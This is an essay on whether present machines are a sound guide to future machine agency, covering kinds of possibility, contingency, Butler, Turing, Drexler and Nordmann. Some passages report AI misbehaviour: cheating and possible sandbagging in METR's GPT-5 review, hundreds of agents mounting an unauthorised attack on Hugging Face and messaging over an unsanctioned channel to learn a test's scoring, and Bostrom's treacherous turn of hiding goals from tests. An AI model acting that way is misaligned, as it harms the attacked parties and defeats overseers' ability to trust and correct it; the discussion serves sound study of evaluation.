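# Judging Future Machine Agency by Present Machines, and Reasoning About Contingent Long-Run Outcomes

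## The question and its terms

Machine agency is the capacity of a machine to pursue goals by choosing its own actions. People have argued since the nineteenth century about whether machines could come to have it in any full sense, and much of the argument is about method. Some people judge future machines by what machines do today, some by how quickly machines are changing, and some by what physics and philosophy allow.

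The method matters because a common sceptical claim, "Machines will not become agents, because no machine is one now," is ambiguous. It could mean that a machine agent would violate the laws of nature, that people could never build one, that one is improbable, or that none will arrive soon.

These claims need different evidence. The claim about nature needs an argument from physics or the philosophy of mind. A survey of existing machines adds almost nothing to that argument, because flight was consistent with physics in 1800 even though no aeroplane existed. The claim about building needs engineering evidence about materials, computing power, money and know-how. The claim that machine agents are improbable needs an estimate, perhaps drawn from comparable past cases. The claim about timing needs evidence about rates of change, and someone can hold it while thinking that machine agents are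 nearly certain eventually. The stated reason supports the timing claim best, since a technology that does not exist today is unlikely to exist next year.

### Kinds of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with ten sentences about what cannot or could not happen, each true for a different reason. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows he is innocent.

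Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Travelling faster than light is not physically possible, but crossing the Atlantic in an hour is, since spacecraft in orbit travel fast enough to do it. Technical possibility is narrower and covers only what people could actually build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* likewise separates technological possibility from theoretical physical possibility. "Could build" may mean with today's knowledge and equipment, or it may mean ever. A sceptic who has established that nobody can build a machine agent in 2026 has therefore not shown that nobody will be able to in 2060.

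A proposition is epistemically possible for a person if what that person knows does not rule it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible. Similarly, someone can correctly say that machines might become agents for all anyone knows, even if some undiscovered fact rules this out.

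Showing that a claim is not ruled out does not show that it is likely. The truth and the falsehood of Goldbach's conjecture both remain open, but they cannot both be more probable than not. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket might win, but none is likely to. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to rule a proposition out, but none of the main proposals implies that every proposition not ruled out is likely. One counts a proposition as possible unless the person's information logically entails that it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this information consists only of experiences and basic beliefs, nearly every claim about the world passes the test, including the claim that the speaker is standing on the moon. Another proposal counts a proposition as possible if its probability is at least *x*, but *x* can be very small, and passing the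 test establishes only that the probability is at least that high.

The same encyclopedia reports that the epistemologists Dougherty and Rysiew offer an explanation for why "machines might become agents" sounds like a warning or a promise. Almost everything is possible in the weak sense, so it would be odd to mention a possibility without a particular reason for taking it seriously, and listeners therefore assume that the speaker has one. If the speaker does have one, the argument rests on that reason, and the word "might" adds nothing to it.

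Claims of possibility can also be careless. The philosopher Ian Hacking imagined a salvage crew whose mate misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody on board knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would show that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate said something false. If he is right, anyone who calls a future open, whether they believe in machine agency or doubt it, has some duty to check the available evidence first.

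### Two senses of contingency

Some people grant that machine agents are possible and add that their arrival would be contingent. Ereshefsky and Turner's *Historicity and explanation* (2019) takes two senses of this word from the philosopher of biology John Beatty. An event is contingent *per se* if it might not have happened or might have happened differently, and contingent *upon* an earlier event if it depends causally on that event.

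An outcome is contingent in the causal sense when it depends on what came before. Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position does not depend on where it started. A whale's present form does depend on its ancestry. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they have rudimentary pelvises because their ancestors walked on four legs and natural selection has not removed the remains. Path dependence is a stronger form of causal contingency in which the later state depends on the order of earlier events, so small early differences can have lasting effects.

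Neither sense of contingency means unpredictability. Ereshefsky and Turner work through a simple case from the philosopher Eric Desjardins, in which history passes two forks and one route leads to a particular outcome. If the branch towards that outcome has a probability of 0.5 at each fork, the outcome has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the first probability drops to 0.2, the outcome's probability drops to 0.1, and that change is what it means for the outcome to depend on the first fork. If both probabilities are instead 0.95, the outcome still might not happen and still depends on the first fork, but its probability is about 0.9, so an observer at the start could predict it with some confidence. Beatty himself links contingency to unpredictability. Ereshefsky and Turner side with Desjardins, whose account lets a contingent outcome be highly probable, and the arithmetic supports them.

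Outcomes are also often unpredictable without being contingent. For example, nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but the answer could not be different from what it is.

In ordinary use, "contingent" suggests long odds. *Spare thoughts on contingency*, an essay on the blog Extinct, distinguishes "minimal contingency", which means only that an outcome was not necessary, from the further suggestion that the outcome needed a series of historical details to turn out just right. Someone who calls machine agency a possible accident of history may mean either. Only the second sense bears on how likely machine agency is, and it needs separate support from estimates of what could happen at each point where events could go different ways.

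### A minimal definition of agency

The definition at the head of this section has two parts. A machine pursues a goal if its behaviour tends towards some result and adjusts when something gets in the way. It chooses its actions if it selects the steps itself rather than carrying out a sequence somebody wrote in advance. A washing machine produces clean clothes by following a fixed sequence, so it fails the second part. Now suppose a researcher asks a program to find out why an experiment crashed. The program picks which records to read, tries a repair, and tries something else when the repair fails. It meets both parts, at least for the length of that job.

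This definition sets a deliberately low bar. It leaves open where the goal came from and whether there is any experience behind the behaviour. Some stronger definitions require goals of the machine's own, understanding, or consciousness. Two people can therefore agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Calling a program an "AI agent" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because developers use the term, with no philosophical meaning, for software in which a language model takes many steps in a row with tools such as a code editor.

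### Capability, performance and potential

"What machines do now" is also ambiguous. It can mean present capability, which is what an existing machine can demonstrably do with suitable instructions, tools and settings, or default performance, which is what the machine does as people ordinarily run it. The potential of successor systems concerns machines that nobody has built yet.

Default performance can greatly understate a model's capability. OpenAI reported that two settings raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. One setting let the model retain its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense a long working history.

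A model might also score low on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, looked into this before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped the evaluators conclude that it was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review found many cases of cheating, which can push a score above real capability. So a test score can be too low or too high. One honest success proves that a machine can do a task, but a machine that fails might still succeed under other conditions.

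Evidence about future models is always indirect. An evaluator can check the claim "This model cannot plan a research project" this week, because it is about present capability. "AI cannot plan a research project" usually covers future models too, so defending it takes either a trend or an argument about what stands in the way. Enthusiasts need the same support for their predictions, but they sometimes describe what they expect of next year's model as if somebody had already observed it.

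### What AI agents do in late 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and often stepped in. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

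OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success without help varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and the company cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents also need close supervision, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, because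 work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

People still mostly choose what to try. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who did the initial training credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

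Outside testing suggests the same. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. Models did badly on the work in METR's new tests that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none useful. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that agents do far less in real work than benchmark trends imply.

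An incident in July bears more directly on agency. OpenAI was testing a large number of agents when many of them mounted an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident and published their account on 26 August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports from METR's figures that some 700 of about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation took part, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not sanctioned. The investigators concluded that the agents' apparent motive was to learn how the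 test was scored.

This looks like agency by the minimal definition, because the agents pursued a result for days, taking steps that no person had chosen for them. It is much weaker evidence of agency in any stronger sense, because the goal seems to have come from the test that people had set. The behaviour was also far from uniform, since some 500 agents did not join. Still, a sceptic who says in late 2026 that no machine is an agent needs one of the stronger definitions for that claim to be true.

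### Four views

People who agree on these facts still draw different conclusions. The novelist Samuel Butler argued in *Erewhon* (1872) that present machines are a poor guide to future ones. Critics of this view answer that claims about future agents must rest on present evidence, and that the mere possibility of a machine is not evidence that anyone will build it. Others think the answer depends on what agency is, since under some definitions no gain in skill would make a machine an agent. Many forecasters think trends are the right evidence, and use the measured pace of change to predict what machines will do and when.

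## The view that present machines are a poor guide to future ones

Samuel Butler made the best-known early case for this view in his novel *Erewhon*. The narrator visits a country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The treatise is mostly about consciousness, but its reasoning applies just as well to agency.

### Butler's argument

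The Erewhonian treatise in the chapter *The Book of the Machines* begins with the earth as a hot round ball whose crust is slowly cooling. A human being who knew no physical science, looking at it then as if at some other world, would have wrongly said that nothing conscious could ever come out of such a cinder. *The Book of the Machines* infers that consciousness may still take new forms that show no sign today, perhaps as different from animal minds as animals are from plants.

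He grants that the machines of his own time have little consciousness, but points out that a mollusc does not have much either. He thinks the present limits of machines give no security against what they may become. He also contrasts the strides machines have made in the last thousand years with the twenty million or so years that he supposes conscious beings have existed.

He then poses a dilemma about behaviour that people call mechanical. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. Perhaps this growth involves some consciousness, in which case the more advanced machines already have the beginnings of it. If it involves none, then human beings, assuming evolution is true, descend from things that had no consciousness, and it isn't improbable in advance that conscious machines should descend from unconscious ones. The one objection he allows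 is that machines seem unable to reproduce. He answers it in the following chapter, *The Machines*, by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and that people do for machines what the bee does for clover.

Other critics say that a steam engine has no will of its own. The last part of *The Machines* replies that the engine's driver has none either, because what he does depends on his constitution and on the forces acting on him. Food and warmth keep him at work much as coal and water keep the engine running.

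The author writes that he fears "none of the existing machines" but does fear how quickly they are turning into something else.

Butler makes the observer of the cooling earth ignorant of all physical science, so the story shows only that a person who knows nothing relevant has no grounds to deny or predict what might happen. The same observer looking at the young Moon would have known just as little, but there, as far as anyone can tell, his denial would have been correct. An observer who knew some chemistry would be better placed, because he could ask what the rock contained and what it might do. Engineers who doubt that machines will become agents think they are in that better position. The story gives them no reason to change their minds unless somebody also shows that their knowledge is too limited to justify their doubt.

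The dilemma has a similar weakness. If a potato's growth counts as consciousness, the standard is so low that machines meet it too, and a sceptic can grant that a steam engine is conscious in this sense and still ask why it should develop any further. Someone who denies that potatoes are conscious has one less reason to think machine minds improbable, but that is not a reason to think them likely.

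The point about speed is stronger and of a different kind. The rate at which machines change is a fact about present machines, so anyone who relies on it is still using present evidence, but gives weight to the direction and pace of change and little to the level machines have reached.

The Erewhonian author also excuses the defects of machines. He admits that machines are less versatile than animals and do badly when something disturbs their normal action, but he says they are still in their infancy. That may be true, but he could say the same about any failure, however long it lasted, so no failure could count against his view.

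### What Butler said about it later

Butler did not offer the argument as his own belief. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines are about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He told Darwin he had developed it for fun and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and some departure from scientific method can make an absurd proposition plausible. He had published an early version in 1863 as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*.

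Some reviewers thought Samuel Butler was mocking the theory of evolution. He denied this in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that he had aimed them at a particular book. His letter to Darwin identifies it as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. That book argues, among other things, that we should presume the mind survives death because nothing we know shows that death destroys it. The machine chapters parody this way of reasoning, which treats a gap in our knowledge as evidence.

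Butler is fairly open about joking in places. An Erewhonian who admires the treatise examines the narrator's tobacco pipe and is delighted to find a rudimentary organ at the bottom of the bowl. Butler also has a rival writer argue that machines are detachable limbs, so that a spade lengthens the digger's forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, the agent is always the person who uses the machine.

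Butler thought the steps of his argument were persuasive but worthless, so a reader who finds them persuasive should want stronger support for the conclusion. An argument can still be good even if its author was joking.

### Turing on the machines people have seen

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing gave a better reason for distrusting what people conclude from existing machines. His paper proposes a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing said he was asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well, not whether the computers then available would.

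Turing called one family of objections "arguments from various disabilities". The objector concedes that machines can do many things but claims that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include having initiative, learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and he suspected that they rest on unconscious induction. A person sees thousands of machines that are ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines must all be like that. Turing compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

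The comparison alone would show only that the sample is small. Turing also proposed a reason why known machines were unrepresentative. He attributed many of their limitations to the very small storage capacity of most machines. Storage was growing, and engineers knew how to increase it further. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits. Turing doubted that satisfactory play in the imitation game would need more than 10⁹, roughly 6,000 times as many, and he thought 10⁷ was practicable with existing techniques.

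Sceptics can still reason from known machines if they identify the feature that limits those machines and argue that future ones will share it. "Machines have lacked initiative because of feature F, and their successors will have F too" is a much better argument than "No machine has shown initiative, so none will", because people can investigate whether F is the cause and whether anyone is removing it.

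Language models now seem to do some of the things on Turing's list. They use words properly by most behavioural standards, and they certainly make mistakes. Whether a machine could fall in love or enjoy strawberries is as disputed as it was in 1950, because those items concern feeling, and more storage would not obviously settle the question.

Turing dealt in the same way with an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote an account in the 1840s of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes, took her to mean only that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem able to think for themselves. He did not read her remark as a verdict on computers in general, as many readers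 do, and thought it left open whether someone could build electronic equipment with this ability. Turing agreed, and said the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think the machines of her time had it. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that originates things. Even a correct account of what people planned to do with the engine was therefore a poor guide to what it could have done.

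Turing's second reply fits current systems better than it fitted those of his day. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, so it would be odd to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

None of this shows that thinking machines will come. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that if he had, he would not have taken such trouble to point out the mistakes in his opponents' views. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

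### The existence-proof argument

Human beings pursue goals by choosing their actions, and their brains are physical systems that obey the laws of nature. This is a positive argument that those laws at least allow physical systems to act as agents.

Someone who thinks that agency belongs to an immaterial soul will reject the claim about brains. Turing answered a version of this objection by saying that it puts a strange limit on God, who could presumably give a soul to an elephant or a machine. People who accept that brains are physical will find the argument hard to resist, and it is enough to refute the claim that a physical agent would break the laws of nature.

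The example of the human brain does not show that a computer could be an agent. Brains are made of living cells, they grow, and they differ from computers in many other ways, so a property of one need not carry over to the other. Defenders usually respond that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. Turing conceded that the nervous system is not such a machine, because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the exact value the analyser would give for pi, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart.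 This reply works if agency consists in producing the right sort of behaviour, but people who think agency also requires something internal will not accept it.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that they have shown at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds perfectly.

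Birds also show that an existence proof is weak evidence of technical possibility. People watched them fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Bacteria prove that a self-copying machine a thousandth of a millimetre long is possible, but engineers have built nothing like it. Both examples show that something is physically possible without showing how to build it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's main objection to speculation about future technology rests on this gap between physical and technical possibility.

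### Exploratory engineering and the assembler dispute

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), tried to narrow the gap with a method he calls exploratory engineering. The exploratory engineer asks what people could build with better tools than they have now, and answers with calculations from known physics. Because nobody can test the design, the engineer picks one that is easy to analyse, even if it would perform poorly, and leaves wide margins for error. The result is a lower bound, a claim that machines at least this good are possible.

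Spaceflight is the usual precedent, because a sound calculation of what it takes to reach orbit existed more than fifty years before anyone got there. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903. It gives a rocket's gain in speed as its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its fuelled mass to its empty mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore weigh about eight times as much with fuel as without it, which is difficult but not absurd, especially if it drops empty stages on the way up.

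Drexler applied the method to what he called molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. His *Nanosystems* (1992) contains the detailed calculations. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such devices could not work. He wrote that controlling a reaction requires controlling all the atoms around it, and that there is no room for that many manipulators because they are made of atoms themselves. He called this the problem of fat fingers, and described a second problem, sticky fingers, in which the atoms would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

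Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can guide reactions precisely. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of material that life makes, and that an assembler for silicon or steel would need a chemistry nobody had described. They disagreed about whether the ribosome, which shows that one kind of molecular assembly is possible, is also evidence for the much more general kind that Drexler wanted.

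In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council sided with neither man. It accepted that people could make such calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile the systems would be, and it recommended funding experiments. Experimenters have made some progress. In 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, which counts against the strongest form of the sticky-fingers objection. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular ring that moves along a track, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. But forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler.

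Drexler may still be right that physics permits assemblers. Governments never paid for a large programme to build them, so the absence of assemblers is weak evidence that they are impossible. It is better evidence that exploratory engineering is a poor way to predict whether or when a machine will be built, because an engineer can describe a finished machine without knowing the steps needed to build it.

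Machine agency is in some ways a worse case for the method and in others a better one. Agency has no equivalent of the rocket equation that would let anyone calculate that a machine of a given size will pursue goals. Turing's estimate of storage was perhaps the nearest thing, but it left the program unspecified. He calculated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could produce about 10⁹ digits in fifty years, and he remarked that some quicker method seemed desirable. On the other hand, people have already spent enormous sums developing the technology, and they have working intermediate machines to examine. Once such machines exist, a calculation about distant possibilities is no longer the best evidence available.

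### Whether anyone will see it coming

If present machines are a poor guide to future ones, it may also be unclear what would count as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI arrives will make people agree that it is close.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it, but somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Each student in a group saw the others sitting calmly and stayed calm too. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm mainly solves this social problem. People often have some evidence of fire already, and the alarm makes it acceptable to leave.

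Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because experts do not know which achievements come shortly before it. Even the people who build a technology can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also recalls asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them offered a high score on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Systems were scoring above 90% by 2019, about when the two years ran out, so the prediction may have been strictly correct but gave very little warning.

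Events since 2023 support his argument about agreement. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems. In May several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, thought these fears were unfounded. Experts now also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, so its arrival will not work as an alarm. According to Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics argue that by reasonable standards it has arrived, but concede that no "bright line" test exists and that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

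His argument is less accurate about how people behave. Governments set up institutes to test AI models, and companies adopted safety rules, without any agreed signal. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, had already doubted that people need one decisive event before they can act together, since they often respond to accumulating evidence, as they did over the ozone layer. The lack of a signal also does not show how near AGI is, because Yudkowsky would expect no signal whether AGI were two years away or fifty.

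### If good behaviour never counts as evidence

People who apply this view to a machine's conduct as well as its abilities can take less reassurance from its good behavior in tests. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the natural precaution of keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaves well. He objects that a clever enough AI with harmful goals would behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and then act on those goals. He calls this change the treacherous turn.

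The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Critics of theism point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They infer that it probably serves none, and argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to judge whether God has reasons for allowing it. Bostrom similarly argues that people cannot infer an AI's real goals from its apparent good behaviour, because the AI may be pursuing a plan too long or too subtle for them to recognise.

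Danaher notes that God is supposed to be the greatest possible being, while an AI would only be far cleverer than people. He also notes that theists use their scepticism to explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom uses his to explain away apparent good. Despite these differences, the two arguments work in a similar way.

The likeness matters because sceptical theism seems to justify too much doubt. Suppose a believer finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding. If, for all the believer knows, the suffering serves some greater good, it is unclear whether to help. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom. An AI that can hide its goals can also hide its intelligence by failing tests on purpose, so a dangerous AI might already exist. Perhaps, Danaher suggests, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was only waiting for the right time to act.

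Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. The first is a *reductio ad absurdum*. Engineers judge their machines by past behaviour, and this mostly works. Rejecting such evidence because a machine might be deceiving us is like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises do not logically guarantee it. On this view, the treacherous turn should be rejected, at least in its sweeping form, though Danaher adds that AI could still be dangerous and deceptive in more ordinary ways. The second conclusion is that Bostrom is right and has not gone far enough. If nobody can trust good behaviour, people should stop AI research altogether. Even the benefits an AI brings would not be reassuring, since they might be part of its plan. Danaher thinks one difference from theism makes this conclusion easier to defend. God is supposed to have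 made everything, so the whole world is evidence about his intentions, but observers of a boxed AI see only what it does in the box.

The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is to limit the scepticism to tests that a harmful system could recognise and pass. A test result is evidence to the extent that safe and unsafe systems would produce different results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has harmful goals, and a safe system would pass a test 99% of the time. If a harmful system cannot recognise the test and would pass only 30% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of harmful goals to about 3%. If it recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, and repeating the test will not help. This reasoning does not undermine induction in general. An employer reasons the same way when discounting good conduct from someone who knows the boss is watching.

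On this reading, the treacherous turn applies only to a system that has harmful goals, can tell when people are testing it, and can plan well enough to hide those goals. Watson could do none of this, so there was no reason to suspect it. Some recent models, however, can tell when they are being tested. Evaluators can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or by examining evidence other than outward behaviour, as METR did when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

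Bostrom anticipates that a sufficiently clever AI would know about such inspection too and would disguise its thinking. If defenders of the treacherous turn give this answer to every possible check, the conditions no longer limit anything and Danaher's *reductio* succeeds. They can avoid that only by saying in advance which observations would reassure them.

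## The view that claims about future agents must rest on present evidence

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argued in *If and Then* (2007) that people who forecast a new kind of machine should say what evidence they have. He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, the idea of using technology to remove the limits of human bodies and minds. Ethicists were then debating whether people would have a right to live indefinitely, and what would happen to privacy once machines could read thoughts. Nordmann objected that nobody knew how to build these technologies, and that the debate itself made it seem as if they were coming.

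### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann uses "if and then" to describe arguments that begin with a technology that might exist one day and end with something people must do now. One of his examples is the claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change our criminal codes to hold machines responsible. He attributes this claim to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others.

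The conditional sentence "If machines become agents, courts will have to decide whether to hold them responsible" may be true even if no machine ever becomes an agent. But a speaker who adds, "So we need to change the law," is also assuming that machine agents are likely enough, and close enough, to make the work worth starting, and he avoids defending this premise by leaving it unstated.

Nordmann's clearest case is about ageing. One can reasonably say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will soon stop ageing is an accomplice to murder. Nordmann quotes nobody who says exactly this. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for anti-ageing research, comes close when he says he sees no difference between saving lives with medicine and saving them by defeating ageing.

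Nordmann contrasts these cases with global warming. "If the trend continues, the sea will cover the Netherlands" is also a conditional, but people used it to raise two questions about the present: whether the trend would continue, and whether anybody could stop it. He remarks that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the warming was real or very plausible, then looked for ways to slow it. They did not have to assume any scientific breakthrough.

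In 1896, the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius, decades before anyone had measured a warming trend. His premise was hypothetical, but he had a physical model that connected the amount of gas to the amount of warming, and Nordmann accepts forecasts that follow from such a model. Nordmann is much more wary of curves that project steady exponential progress, such as one he found for brain–machine interfaces. There was no model like Arrhenius's for machine agency in 2007, and there still isn't.

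### Physical possibility and the burden of proof

A speaker can drop the "if" more easily when listeners confuse what is physically possible with what is technically possible. Nordmann thinks many promises about nanotechnology assume that people can engineer anything the laws of nature allow. He cites the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who made a similar complaint about the philosophy of mind. Urquhart observed that a program that succeeds at Turing's imitation game exists mathematically, but that this does not mean anyone could build it with limited time and memory.

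Urquhart's example is out of date, because language models now hold typed conversations that people often cannot tell from a human's. His distinction is still sound, because it took engineering work to show that such a program could be built.

Nordmann wanted scientists to help the public with this distinction. In *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about a meeting near Edinburgh, the physicist Richard Jones reports Nordmann saying that as a citizen he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that does not contradict a few laws of nature. Nordmann also supported a call for an academy of science to report on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The US National Research Council committee that sided with neither Drexler nor Smalley produced roughly that kind of report.

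Nordmann also complains that speculators reverse the burden of proof. Someone who wants action on global warming has to produce evidence of the threat, but Nordmann thinks Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord put the burden on their opponents. In a 2006 article they proposed a test for "status quo bias", an unjustified preference for how things are. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence seems to think it is now at its best level, and Bostrom and Ord ask that person for a reason. If the person can't give one, they suspect bias. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when biologists cannot give it, claim equal standing for their own doctrine.

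The comparison is unfair to Bostrom and Ord. Their test is about whether a change would be good, so a person who calls enhancement undesirable does owe a reason, but the test does not require anyone to disprove that enhancement is coming. Nordmann's principle works better for forecasts. Someone who says machines will never be agents has as much to prove as someone who says they will. But a legislator who makes no forecast, and only asks why she should spend time on a law for machine criminals, has nothing to prove, and the people who want the law have to persuade her.

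### Bostrom's "big assumption"

Nordmann accuses Bostrom of a plainer mistake in another passage from 2006, where he says Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI therefore makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that it is important to consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines within fifty years.

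Bostrom's claim was slightly different. He compared how well supported two assumptions are, and both can be unsupported without being equally likely. If you know nothing about a stranger, you should not assume either that her birthday is in March or that it isn't, but the second is about eleven times as likely. His conclusion is also modest, since people can consider a possibility they think improbable.

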